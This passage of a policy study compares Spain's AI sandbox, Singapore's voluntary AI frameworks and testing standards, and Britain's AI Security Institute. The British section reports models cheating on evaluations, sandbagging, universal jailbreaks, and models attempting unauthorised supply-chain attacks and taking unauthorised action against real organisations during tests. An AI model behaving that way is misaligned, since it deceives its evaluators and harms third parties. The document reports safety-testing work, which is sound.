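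Spain had access to the Commission, which helped launch the pilot and worked with the Spanish government on the decree. The decree allowed for monthly meetings that Commission staff could attend, and staff from the EU's AI Office came to the closing event. The decree also allowed the results to go to the Commission for use in European guidelines. No public document, however, shows that Spain proposed a passage and the Commission accepted it. Spain is not named in the draft or in the final recitals. The ministry had good reason to advertise such a success at the closing event, but its account doesn't mention one. Spanish officials may well have persuaded their colleagues in meetings that left no public record, but the texts alone support only a weak claim of influence.

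### Guidelines and standards

Spain's lessons were less relevant to the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems. The Act requires those guidelines to explain, with examples, which systems count as high-risk, whereas most of Spain's guides cover what a company must do once its system counts. Spain's most likely contribution was the worked examples used throughout its guides, which include a face-recognition time clock, software that recommends staff for promotion and a tool that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. Neither AESIA, in its announcement of the guides, nor the ministry, in its account of the closing event, claimed that the Commission had used any of these examples.

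Standards looked more promising at first. CEN and CENELEC said at the 2022 launch that they looked forward to seeing how the results could "feed into European Standards". Their joint AI committee was then at an early stage, when a national delegation with test results could have shaped the main choices. By the time AESIA published its guides, the committee had missed its August 2025 deadline. Büthe and Mattli's rule that settled questions stay closed suggests that the delay hurt Spain's influence most in standards.

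So far, the European standards seem to be shaping Spain's guides rather than the reverse. AESIA presents the guides as non-binding help until European rules are ready and promises to revise them as the standards develop. It expects them to remain useful because it thinks the standards will mostly set out what companies should achieve, while the guides give ways to achieve it. That is plausible, and it would give Spain some influence over how companies comply even if the standards included nothing from Spain. A Polish start-up, for example, could download the risk management workbook, but AESIA has not said how many companies outside Spain use it.

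The 2026 amendments may give Spain another opportunity for influence. They require the Commission to ask the standards bodies for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and older product laws. Spain has applied its checklists to AI systems for machinery and healthcare, so it could contribute that experience from the start.

### No sign of a general-purpose model

Under the decree, Spain could have admitted general-purpose systems and what it called "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The decree set separate selection criteria for them, including a foundation model's impact on the economy and society. When pre-registration opened in October 2023, the website ESMARTCITY (2023) still listed them among the systems the government would select.

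A year later the government dropped the idea. The December 2024 call required each application to contain a high-risk system, and Ahern's description of the chosen projects includes no general-purpose model. The projects included the two employment tools and systems for credit scoring, age verification, transcribing emergency calls and giving early warning of trouble in crowds. Some of these products may run on another company's large model, but the sandbox examined the products themselves.

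This is unsurprising because the final Act has the AI Office, not AESIA, supervise general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments moved more power to Brussels. Orrick reports that the AI Office now exclusively supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built on the same provider's general-purpose model. The final sandbox regulation lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for those systems. Spain's pilot therefore offers no direct evidence about how to regulate frontier AI, and a future Spanish sandbox is unlikely to host the leading developers' own assistants.

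### Other countries' sandboxes

Similar sandboxes elsewhere would suggest that other governments were learning from Spain, but few had got far enough to compare. Ahern surveyed the member states' public plans in June 2025 and found that Spain had the only working AI Act sandbox. Five countries were actively preparing one (Lithuania, Latvia, Poland, Croatia and Finland), and another four had announced firm intentions. Sixteen had published no detailed plans, and Greece is missing from the lists. Marcelin repeated the count in March 2026 and found no second working sandbox. Since then the amendments have removed the urgency by giving governments until August 2027 to set one up.

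The early plans don't suggest that countries were copying Spain's institutions. Spain created a new agency to supervise AI. Finland chose its transport and communications agency to run the sandbox, Czechia its standards agency, and Lithuania relied partly on its communications regulator. Hungary's plan for a single AI office is closer to the Spanish model. Every government is preparing a sandbox because the Act requires it to, and that would be true even if Spain had done nothing. Ahern also suggests that experience with fintech sandboxes helped the countries that moved early.

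As more sandboxes open, companies will be able to compare them. Ahern and Marcelin both worry that providers will choose the least demanding one, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". A government that wants to attract start-ups has a reason to be known as lenient, and regulators in different countries might then interpret the same requirement differently.

Ahern proposes coordination through common guidance from the Commission and the AI Board, on which all member states sit. The final regulation goes some way towards this. National authorities should use the same admission criteria and templates, and may adapt a template only where strictly necessary. A company that finishes a lenient sandbox also gains less than it might hope, because it still has to complete a conformity assessment.

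This reply is only partly convincing. Common templates do more to standardise paperwork than to standardise how strictly each country's officials interpret "appropriate" human oversight. The regulation also aims for authorities to recognise one another's sandbox results, and assessors should take a positive view of exit reports. A lenient report from one country could therefore help the company that holds it in the other 26. Only one working sandbox is on record, so nobody has yet been able to test whether companies seek out lenient sandboxes, and Spain's decree limited the choice further by requiring a base in Spain.

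Ahern also raises the opposite possibility, that companies will avoid AI sandboxes because ordinary law still applies inside them and participants have to show regulators their trade secrets and perhaps their mistakes. Spain received 44 applications for twelve places, which is mildly reassuring about demand, at least where help is free and the rules are new.

Pressure for more flexible sandboxes is growing outside AI. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. On 4 December member states agreed on common principles accepting that sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*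 (2026). Spain's AI sandbox offered advice about the rules but no exemptions from them.

AESIA plans further calls for applicants under an AI bill that the Spanish government approved on 26 May 2026 and parliament still has to pass. The bill would let other Spanish regulators open AI sandboxes in the sectors they supervise. It would also require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox, whereas the EU regulation calls for their involvement only where a project touches their field. If parliament keeps that clause, Spain will have one of the more demanding sandboxes when companies can start choosing between them.

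## Did Singapore's voluntary frameworks become international standards?

Singapore's AI frameworks are voluntary, but they have spread in Southeast Asia. The regional guide on AI governance, which is also voluntary, repeats parts of Singapore's framework almost word for word. Singapore has had less success with formal standards so far. It has persuaded ISO and IEC to start work on a document about testing generative AI, but that document was still an early draft in mid-2026.

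### From a framework to a sandbox

IMDA, which serves as Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) under the country's privacy law, began with a discussion paper in June 2018 and turned it into the framework that ministers took to Davos in January 2019. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) was openly meant for foreign as well as local readers, as a contribution to "the global discussion on the ethics of AI".

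The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) rests on two principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should put human interests first. Most of the text is practical advice on how a company should organise itself, how much to involve people in decisions, how to manage data and models, and what to tell customers and staff. It is for organisations that deploy AI on a large scale and expressly excludes those that only update office software that now includes some AI.

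The officials collected existing ethical principles in an annex rather than trying to invent new ones, and credited feedback from expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, attributes this to Singapore's size. The country expected to be a "price-taker" in AI rules, accepting terms that bigger markets set. Some of what Singapore later exported had therefore come from abroad.

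AI Verify, a testing toolkit, followed in May 2022. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) extended the advice to models that produce text, images and other media.

In 2025 Singapore moved from advice to trials. A pilot paired companies that were using generative AI with specialist testing firms, and a permanent sandbox opened that summer. Unlike Spain's, the sandbox doesn't prepare participants for a particular law. Andrews, in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, reports that IMDA wants it to make testing easier for companies, supply material for technical standards and help a market for AI testing to grow. In the pilot, an outside firm examined one of Standard Chartered's generative AI applications. A senior manager at the bank said the exercise let it compare its own methods with those of other testers. This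 favourable account comes from one participant and includes no figures on what the testers found.

The newest framework covers AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, for instance by making a payment or changing a customer database. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, it appeared on 22 January 2026, again at Davos. It advises companies to:

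- choose suitable tasks and limit what an agent can reach
- decide which steps need a person's approval
- test and control the agent throughout its life
- inform and train the people who use it

IMDA revised its agentic AI framework within four months. The May version has more on systems in which several agents interact, agents bought from other companies, and people's tendency to trust a machine that has usually been right, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). More than 60 companies commented, and Google and Tencent were among those that supplied case studies, as MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports. This shows that big companies find the framework worth their time, but not how many follow it. Following it is optional, although Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces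 New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

### How AI Verify works

A company uses AI Verify to assess its own AI system on its own computers, so its code and data stay private. The toolkit combines a technical test, which runs the model and measures how it behaves, with a process check, which covers documents such as a risk assessment or a record of why the company chose one model over another.

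The pilot version of 2022 listed eleven principles, but it assessed only eight, and only three of those by running the model.

| Method in the 2022 version | Principles |
|---|---|
| Technical tests and process checks | Explainability; robustness; fairness |
| Process checks only | Transparency; repeatability; safety; accountability; human agency and oversight |
| No assessment yet | Security; data governance; inclusive growth and well-being |

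Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. One tool estimates how much each piece of information, such as income or past debts, influenced the model's answer. Another tests whether the model still works when given unexpected data. To test fairness, the bank names a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and answers a series of questions that lead it to a suitable measure. If the model would have approved 90% of the men in the bank's records who repaid their loans, but only 80% of the women who did, the report would show the ten-point gap.

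The pilot version had no thresholds, so the bank would not learn whether ten points is too much. IMDA thought the technology and test methods were changing too fast to set any. In the process check, the bank would then answer whether it had recorded its reasons for using that measure of fairness, and the report would show whether the document existed.

AI Verify helps a company support its own claims about a system. It doesn't certify that the system is safe, ethical or free of bias, and IMDA never presented it as doing so. The 2022 version was weak on safety, which it assessed entirely from paperwork. Companies also assessed their own systems, a problem that the later pilot and sandbox partly addressed by using outside testers.

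IMDA has since expanded the toolkit. *Singapore Launches New Global AI Initiatives at ATxSummit 2025*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, reports that the framework behind it now also covers the risks of generative AI.

### Singapore's wording in the ASEAN guide

In February 2024, the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, launched the *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide names Singapore's framework as an earlier example and uses the same basic plan (ASEAN, 2024).

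| Part | Singapore's framework, 2020 | ASEAN guide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Organisations that deploy AI | Developers, deployers and policymakers |
| Principles | Two | Seven |
| Internal governance | Structures, roles and controls | Same heading and definition |
| Human involvement | Depends on the likelihood and severity of harm | Same heading, definition and method |
| Operations management | Data and models | Same heading and definition |
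| Stakeholder communication | Disclosure and feedback | Same heading and definition |
| Advice to governments | None | National and regional recommendations |

The ASEAN guide defines the four main areas in the same words as Singapore's framework, with only small differences in punctuation. Two of the headings show that the drafters used the 2020 edition. In 2019 Singapore called the section on human involvement "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" and the one on communication "Customer Relationship Management". It renamed both in 2020, and the ASEAN guide uses the new names.

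Smaller details also suggest that the ASEAN guide drew on Singapore's framework. The framework's 2020 edition told companies to consider the nature of a possible harm, whether anyone could reverse it and whether human involvement was practical. The ASEAN guide lists the same three considerations. Both documents also describe a person who supervises a system and can step in as "over the loop", while many other texts, including the EU's ethics guidelines, use "on the loop". The guide also adapts its risk assessment template from one by the PDPC, according to National Law Review.

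Singapore's text reached the ASEAN guide because IMDA led the drafting. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance* adds that the agency consulted the other member states, ASEAN's foreign partners and large companies. This is the government's own account, but the matching text supports it. In *Governing intelligence*, a Singapore Management University study, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) also see Singapore's influence in the guide.

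The drafters also consulted UNESCO and EU documents, which may account for the longer list of principles but not for four identical definitions. On the four questions about influence, this is a much better case than Spain's because the framework came first, the shared content is specific, the route is known, and shared sources can't explain the match.

It is weaker evidence of persuasion, because the other governments accepted a draft that Singapore had prepared rather than comparing the world's frameworks and choosing Singapore's. They also changed or added a fair amount, including the definition of AI and advice to respect local norms.

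Leading the first draft gave Singapore further chances to shape ASEAN's guidance. The guide recommended a regional working group on AI, which ASEAN set up the next month and IMDA chairs. The group then wrote a supplement on generative AI, which ASEAN (2025) published. One of its four case studies is Project Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit for testing language models. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes the supplement's nine recommendations as "generally similar" to those in Singapore's own generative AI framework. ASEAN (2025) also drew on the original guide's recommendations for its plan for responsible AI up to 2030.

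There is much less evidence that the guide has changed practice within member states. It is voluntary and does not change national laws. The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024) credited Singapore with progress towards regional standards but expected implementation to be "sporadic" and to vary by country. ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, warned that the checks would be disproportionately expensive for small firms and that the region might lack people with the skills to do them. The guide's drafters also concede that a central ethics board may be too much for a small company.

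Allen and colleagues question more generally whether Singapore's voluntary guidance would work as well in countries that copy it. Singapore is small and rich, its government works closely with business, and it can legislate quickly if the guidance fails. Other countries may not share those conditions.

### What a crosswalk commits anyone to

IMDA has also matched AI Verify to better-known frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing an organisation's use of AI.

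The bank in the earlier example could use the American crosswalk to find which NIST recommendation its documented risk assessment helps to meet. It could then use one set of records for both frameworks and see what was still missing. Mastercard's deputy chief privacy officer for AI told Andrews that Singapore's attention to NIST and ISO lets a company apply "a consistent set of controls across multiple geographies".

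The crosswalks create few commitments. They don't oblige an American agency to accept an AI Verify report, or Singapore to follow NIST if NIST revises its framework. A good report also doesn't qualify a company for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which requires an independent auditor to examine how the company manages AI. Matched documents can still differ in how demanding they are. For example, one may require a written policy where the other requires proof that the policy works.

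Crosswalks are also poor evidence that ideas spread from Singapore. NIST published its profile for generative AI in July 2024. Singapore extended AI Verify to generative AI in May 2025 and produced a crosswalk to the NIST profile at the same time, so on that subject it followed the United States. It has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, with a programme to accredit the bodies that certify companies. Adopting outside standards is sensible for a small trading economy, and it fits the "price-taker" description.

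### The draft standard on testing generative AI

Singapore's most direct attempt to write an international rule is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for testing generative AI systems. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore announced that Singapore had put it forward in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), published on 20 April 2026, the day the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI began a week of meetings in Singapore.

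The proposed standard would cover two common methods of testing AI systems. In benchmarking, testers give a system a prepared set of questions and score its answers. In red teaming, people or other models attack the system with prompts meant to make it misbehave, and adapt as they learn what works. At present, two testing firms can use these methods on the same chatbot and produce results that nobody can compare.

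The proposal was older than the announcement suggested. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that national bodies had finished voting on the proposal by 10 June 2025. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, from Germany's institute (DIN), dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025. In June 2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, meaning the committee had registered it. A working group had prepared a draft, which the committee still had to refine and approve.

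The project is also for a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or experts aren't ready to agree on a full international standard. It covers only generative AI systems that take text and return text, so a pure image generator falls outside it. It also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which leaves out other threats such as someone corrupting the training data.

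The standards bodies' public entries don't name the country that made the proposal. But the Singaporean agencies said it was Singapore while hosting the committee that had voted on it. Committee members would have quickly noticed a false claim, so there is little reason to doubt the agencies.

It is harder to judge how much of the content came from Singapore. The agencies say the content builds on the sandbox, the AI Verify toolkit and a newer "starter kit" for testing applications based on language models. The sandbox opened in the summer of 2025, after the vote, so it could have influenced later drafts but not the original proposal.

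BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page where the British standards body invited comments, makes the case for the project. It mentions Singapore's Moonshot toolkit once, as an example alongside Britain's Inspect. It also cites a Japanese guide to red teaming and joint tests by AI safety institutes, and it relies heavily on existing ISO documents about software and AI testing. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is contributing to the text.

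Singapore therefore seems to have contributed most to the choice of subject and the outline. That still matters, because Büthe and Mattli found that experts settle the scope early and seldom reopen it. One early choice was to describe what a good assessment should address without giving figures such as a minimum number of prompts. AI Verify had similarly avoided thresholds, but so do many standards that Singapore did not influence.

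China is doing the same thing on a far larger scale. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes an international guide to handling the risks of generative AI that China has drafted with several other countries. The guide's title closely matches that of a project the Singaporean proposal is meant to complement. Chinese officials call theirs the first proposed international standard on governing generative AI, while Singapore calls its own the first for testing it. According to a linked Xinhua headline from the same day, China is leading work on 78 AI standards. That figure doesn't measure their quality, but few mid-sized states could staff that many working groups, so Singapore has done better to pick one gap and fill it early.

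### A meeting place for rivals

Singapore can also attract both American and Chinese participants. The April 2026 committee meeting was the first in Southeast Asia, and the hosts expected more than 35 national standards bodies and over 250 experts, including delegations from the United States and China. During the week, the hosts worked with the American National Standards Institute to train officials from other ASEAN states in standards work. They also held an ISO workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. If those officials later join working groups, Singapore will have sympathetic colleagues there, though they won't necessarily vote with it.

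In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of more than a hundred people, including researchers from leading American AI companies and from Chinese universities, to discuss which problems in AI safety most needed work. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which builds on an international scientific report chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

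The Consensus sorts research into three areas: measuring how dangerous a system is (assessment), building systems that behave as intended (development), and monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong (control). These are meant as layers, each of which may catch what the others miss. The participants also looked for research that competitors could share, since an accident would hurt all of them.

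The Singapore Consensus is closer to the concerns of frontier AI than the Model Framework, which was written with loan applications and product recommendations in mind. It is also the least binding of Singapore's AI documents, with no funding and no assigned work for laboratories. Many of its priorities were already on the participants' own agendas, so a new research grant that matches one of them would be weak evidence of influence. Much stronger evidence would be a funder citing the Consensus as its reason for a grant, or a joint project between American and Chinese laboratories that began at the meeting.

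The meeting does show that Singapore can get people from rival powers to agree on a text about AI safety at a time when their governments find it difficult. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Singapore supplied a platform and some wording at the first stage of a norm's life. Singapore also belongs to the AI Security Institute's international network for testing advanced models, and in 2024 it worked with Rwanda on an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which shares practical experience with governments that have few specialists.

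### Do the tools spread because they ask so little?

A sceptic could attribute most of this success to how little the frameworks require rather than to their merits. An ASEAN minister can endorse a voluntary guide without a new law, budget or regulator, and without upsetting investors. A company that runs AI Verify can't fail, because there is no pass mark. On this view, governments readily endorsed the ASEAN guide, as they had signed many welfare treaties, because they didn't have to change anything.

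The objection fits the frameworks well. Singapore had its own reasons to regulate lightly. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum told Andrews that if Singapore moved too quickly, companies could take advantage of different rules elsewhere and the country could lose growth. Allen and colleagues describe the approach as "quasi-regulation", in which a government tries to influence businesses without formal rules, and they link it to Singapore's position between the United States and China.

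Singapore's defenders can reply that test methods should come before laws, because a law that tells companies to test their systems for bias or dangerous behaviour means little until people agree on how to run the tests. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, has said she hopes industry will help create "soft" standards that can later become formal ones. The EU's experience supports her. Its lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

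This is a good argument for ISO/IEC 42119-8 but a weaker one for general advice about ethics boards and staff training, which has been around since 2019 and would be hard for a regulator to enforce. If the finished test standard explains how to red-team a chatbot but not how many successful attacks are too many, a legislature that refers to it will still have to set the limit, and companies can be expected to push back hardest on that decision.

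Choy Sauw Kook, a director-general at Enterprise Singapore, told the April meeting that "Impact is measured by adoption", which depends on credible testing, certification and accreditation (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). By that measure, 42119-8 has had no impact yet, because there is no finished text to adopt. The first test will come when a regulator or a large customer, preferably outside Singapore, requires a supplier to follow it.

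## Did Britain's AI Security Institute change how frontier models are tested?

Singapore has a draft standard for testing AI that nobody has used yet. Britain started with the testing instead. It hired people who could test frontier models, persuaded leading developers to give them access before release, and gave away the software they used. It is only now trying to write international standards.

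Britain's AI Security Institute came closer to frontier AI than the other experiments so far. Leading American developers regularly let it test their models before release and have fixed weaknesses its staff found, and evaluators in other countries use its software. But no developer has to hand over a model or follow the institute's advice, and in September 2026 a request from the White House interrupted its access to new American models.

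### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on large AI models with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. That November, Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their new models. At the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

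According to Eastern Eye, a British weekly, some critics thought the institute would slow innovation or repeat work that companies were already doing. The second criticism had some basis. OpenAI had let an outside group, now called METR, examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but Britain then made a government one of the testers.

The AI Security Institute started quickly. By February 2024 it had hired 23 more researchers and begun examining unreleased models, according to its progress reports. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributed its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent" in an interview with Marta Granados Hernández for the online journal of CEPA, a Washington think tank. Bradley is not a neutral judge, but few other governments had all four of these advantages in 2023.

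The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, many times what Spain set aside for its whole sandbox. It has more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many as in May 2024, and priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The government's page *AI Security Institute* now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced another £500 million, though the institute will have to share it with cyber defence and with protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

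Hiring from the laboratories made the tests possible, though the recruits may share the developers' assumptions about which risks matter. Granados Hernández thinks the hiring also helped the companies trust the institute. A government without such people would have had little to offer in exchange for access.

### What an evaluation involves

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director at the time (Beaumont, 2025). An evaluation typically begins when a developer gives the institute access to a model, often before its public release.

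Testers need to know whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it could copy itself to other computers without permission. They also need to know whether its safeguards would stop an ordinary user from getting such help. A model may contain a great deal of information about dangerous chemistry and reliably refuse to discuss it. Testing the safeguards alone isn't enough, because they can fail after release, and thieves can steal a model and remove them.

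The simplest tests are benchmarks, like those in Singapore's draft standard. Harder tests give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a flaw in a practice computer network. Testers repeat each task because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on another. They also have to decide how much computing power the model can use. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits changes a model's measured ability, so a reassuringly low score may only mean that the testers set the limit too low.

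Scores can also mislead when models cheat or underperform. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This is one reason its staff read records of what a model did as well as checking whether it reached the goal. The institute has also compared ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", when a model performs worse in a test than it could. Some questions, such as how well AI can persuade people, need human subjects. The institute's researchers studied persuasion in an experiment with more than 76,000 participants, and the journal *Science* published the results.

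The institute gives the developer its findings, including particular weaknesses, and sometimes helps fix them. The developer then decides what to change and whether to release the model. The institute also shares what it learns with the rest of government, including the security services.

The public had to wait until December 2025 for the AI Security Institute's first public overview, which came after two years of testing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed, among other results, that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from 9% in late 2023 to 50%. Such a trend is useful to governments that can't run the tests themselves, but they can learn little from it about whether a particular company dealt with a particular problem.

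### Weaknesses in GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known case of a developer making changes after British tests. According to CEPA, before the release the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help developing biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all in time.

Other accounts broadly support this. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the British institute and its American counterpart as a way to build more secure systems. NIST, which houses the American body, credits the two bodies' joint work with "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Beaumont writes that tests of the two companies' protections against biological misuse revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests.

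These accounts are good evidence that the tests changed something. CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity news site, reports that the government researchers found previously unknown weaknesses. The companies' own teams had therefore missed them, which answers the early complaint that the institute would only repeat those teams' work.

The word "all" can only refer to the weaknesses that testers found and reported, and others may have remained. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. Its tests have made particular models harder to misuse, but its own staff can still bypass their safeguards.

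GPT-5 may also be an unusually favourable case. Both the institute and the company look good when a weakness is found and repaired, so each has a reason to publicise it. They would have less reason to publicise a weakness that the company disputed or left in place to meet a launch date. To judge how typical GPT-5 was, outsiders would need to know how many weaknesses the institute reported to each company and what the company did about each one.

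The institute publishes some results that its partners would probably rather not see. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That makes it harder to dismiss the institute as a source of free publicity for developers.

In a 2026 assessment, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies AI policy, praised the AI Security Institute's "world-leading work", CEPA reports. The praise is for the quality of the work and doesn't show whether companies acted on the results.

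### Claude Mythos

The institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had a different purpose. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Some people suspected the company was exaggerating, and the institute was in a position to check.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the design. The first part used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

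Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. For the second part, the institute used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on computers that run industrial equipment.

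The institute's testers had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. CEPA turned this into a warning that Mythos could break into "previously secure critical infrastructure", which the published results don't support.

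Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the simulations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that sceptics emphasised the similarity between the two models' scores. The British evidence suggests that the advance was real but Anthropic's lead was brief.

The tests also went out of date quickly. In May a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Models had now completed both simulations, and the institute said future ones would include active defenders. In November 2025 it had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models then comfortably exceeded that pace,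 according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The Mythos evaluation seems to have helped defenders more than Anthropic, which had restricted the model before the institute published anything. The institute advised organisations with weak security to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. Governments and companies could plan around an independent measurement instead of a developer's announcement.

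Testing such models is also dangerous. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests and examined why one of the models involved, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack. A country copying the institute will need to pay for secure facilities as well as skilled testers.

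### Seventeen days without new models

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on agreements with developers, who decide what to share and when. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A tester who can only send questions to a finished product will miss problems that one with access to its internal safeguards would find.

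In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and one gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Bradley calls the institute's partnership with the American government "very robust", but these events make that look optimistic.

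On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two policy writers, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That is the time between the first press report and the report of the reversal, so Anthropic's restriction may have lasted somewhat longer.

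The institute can still test models that anyone can download. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. It separately found that two other downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain's access is therefore most secure for models slightly behind the frontier, where an early warning is less useful.

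Parliament could give the institute a right to examine models, but so far it hasn't. A reasonable argument for leaving things as they are is that companies may show more to a body that can't punish them, and that a developer that disliked a British law could launch its product elsewhere first. This argument has been weaker since September. If access depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the developers', the institute can lose access even if it has excellent relations with every developer.

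### Institutes in other countries

Many governments have since set up bodies with similar names. The United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia joined Britain in founding an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. CEPA says Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have created institutes since then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain often helped set them up.

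The membership list makes them look more alike than they are.

| Body | Start | Difference from the British institute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2023 | Belongs to the federal standards agency |
| Japan | 2024 | Concentrates on guides to testing |
| Singapore | 2024 | Based at a university research centre |
| Canada | 2024 | Pays outside researchers for much of its work |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Regulator that can fine developers |
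| France | 2025 | Coordinates existing public bodies |

Britain was first, but only just ahead of the United States, which announced its institute during the Bletchley summit. Officials in both countries must have been planning at the same time. Later institutes had a British example to study, and there are documented ways they could have learned from it. Britain's institute agreed to work with a French research centre in February 2024 and with its American counterpart that April. The British and American institutes planned to test models together, share access and exchange staff. A partnership with Canada followed in May.

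The main rival explanation is that ChatGPT alarmed every government at about the same time. That explains why governments wanted to act, but not why so many set up a technical institute, mostly without powers, instead of writing a law or enlarging a regulator. Britain very likely influenced that choice. As with the fintech sandbox, the name and general idea spread faster than the details.

The institute's access to models has been the hardest part of its work to copy. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos, it allowed only one body outside the United States, the British institute, to evaluate the model. An institute without such access can study published models and write guidance, but it can't warn a developer about a weakness before release.

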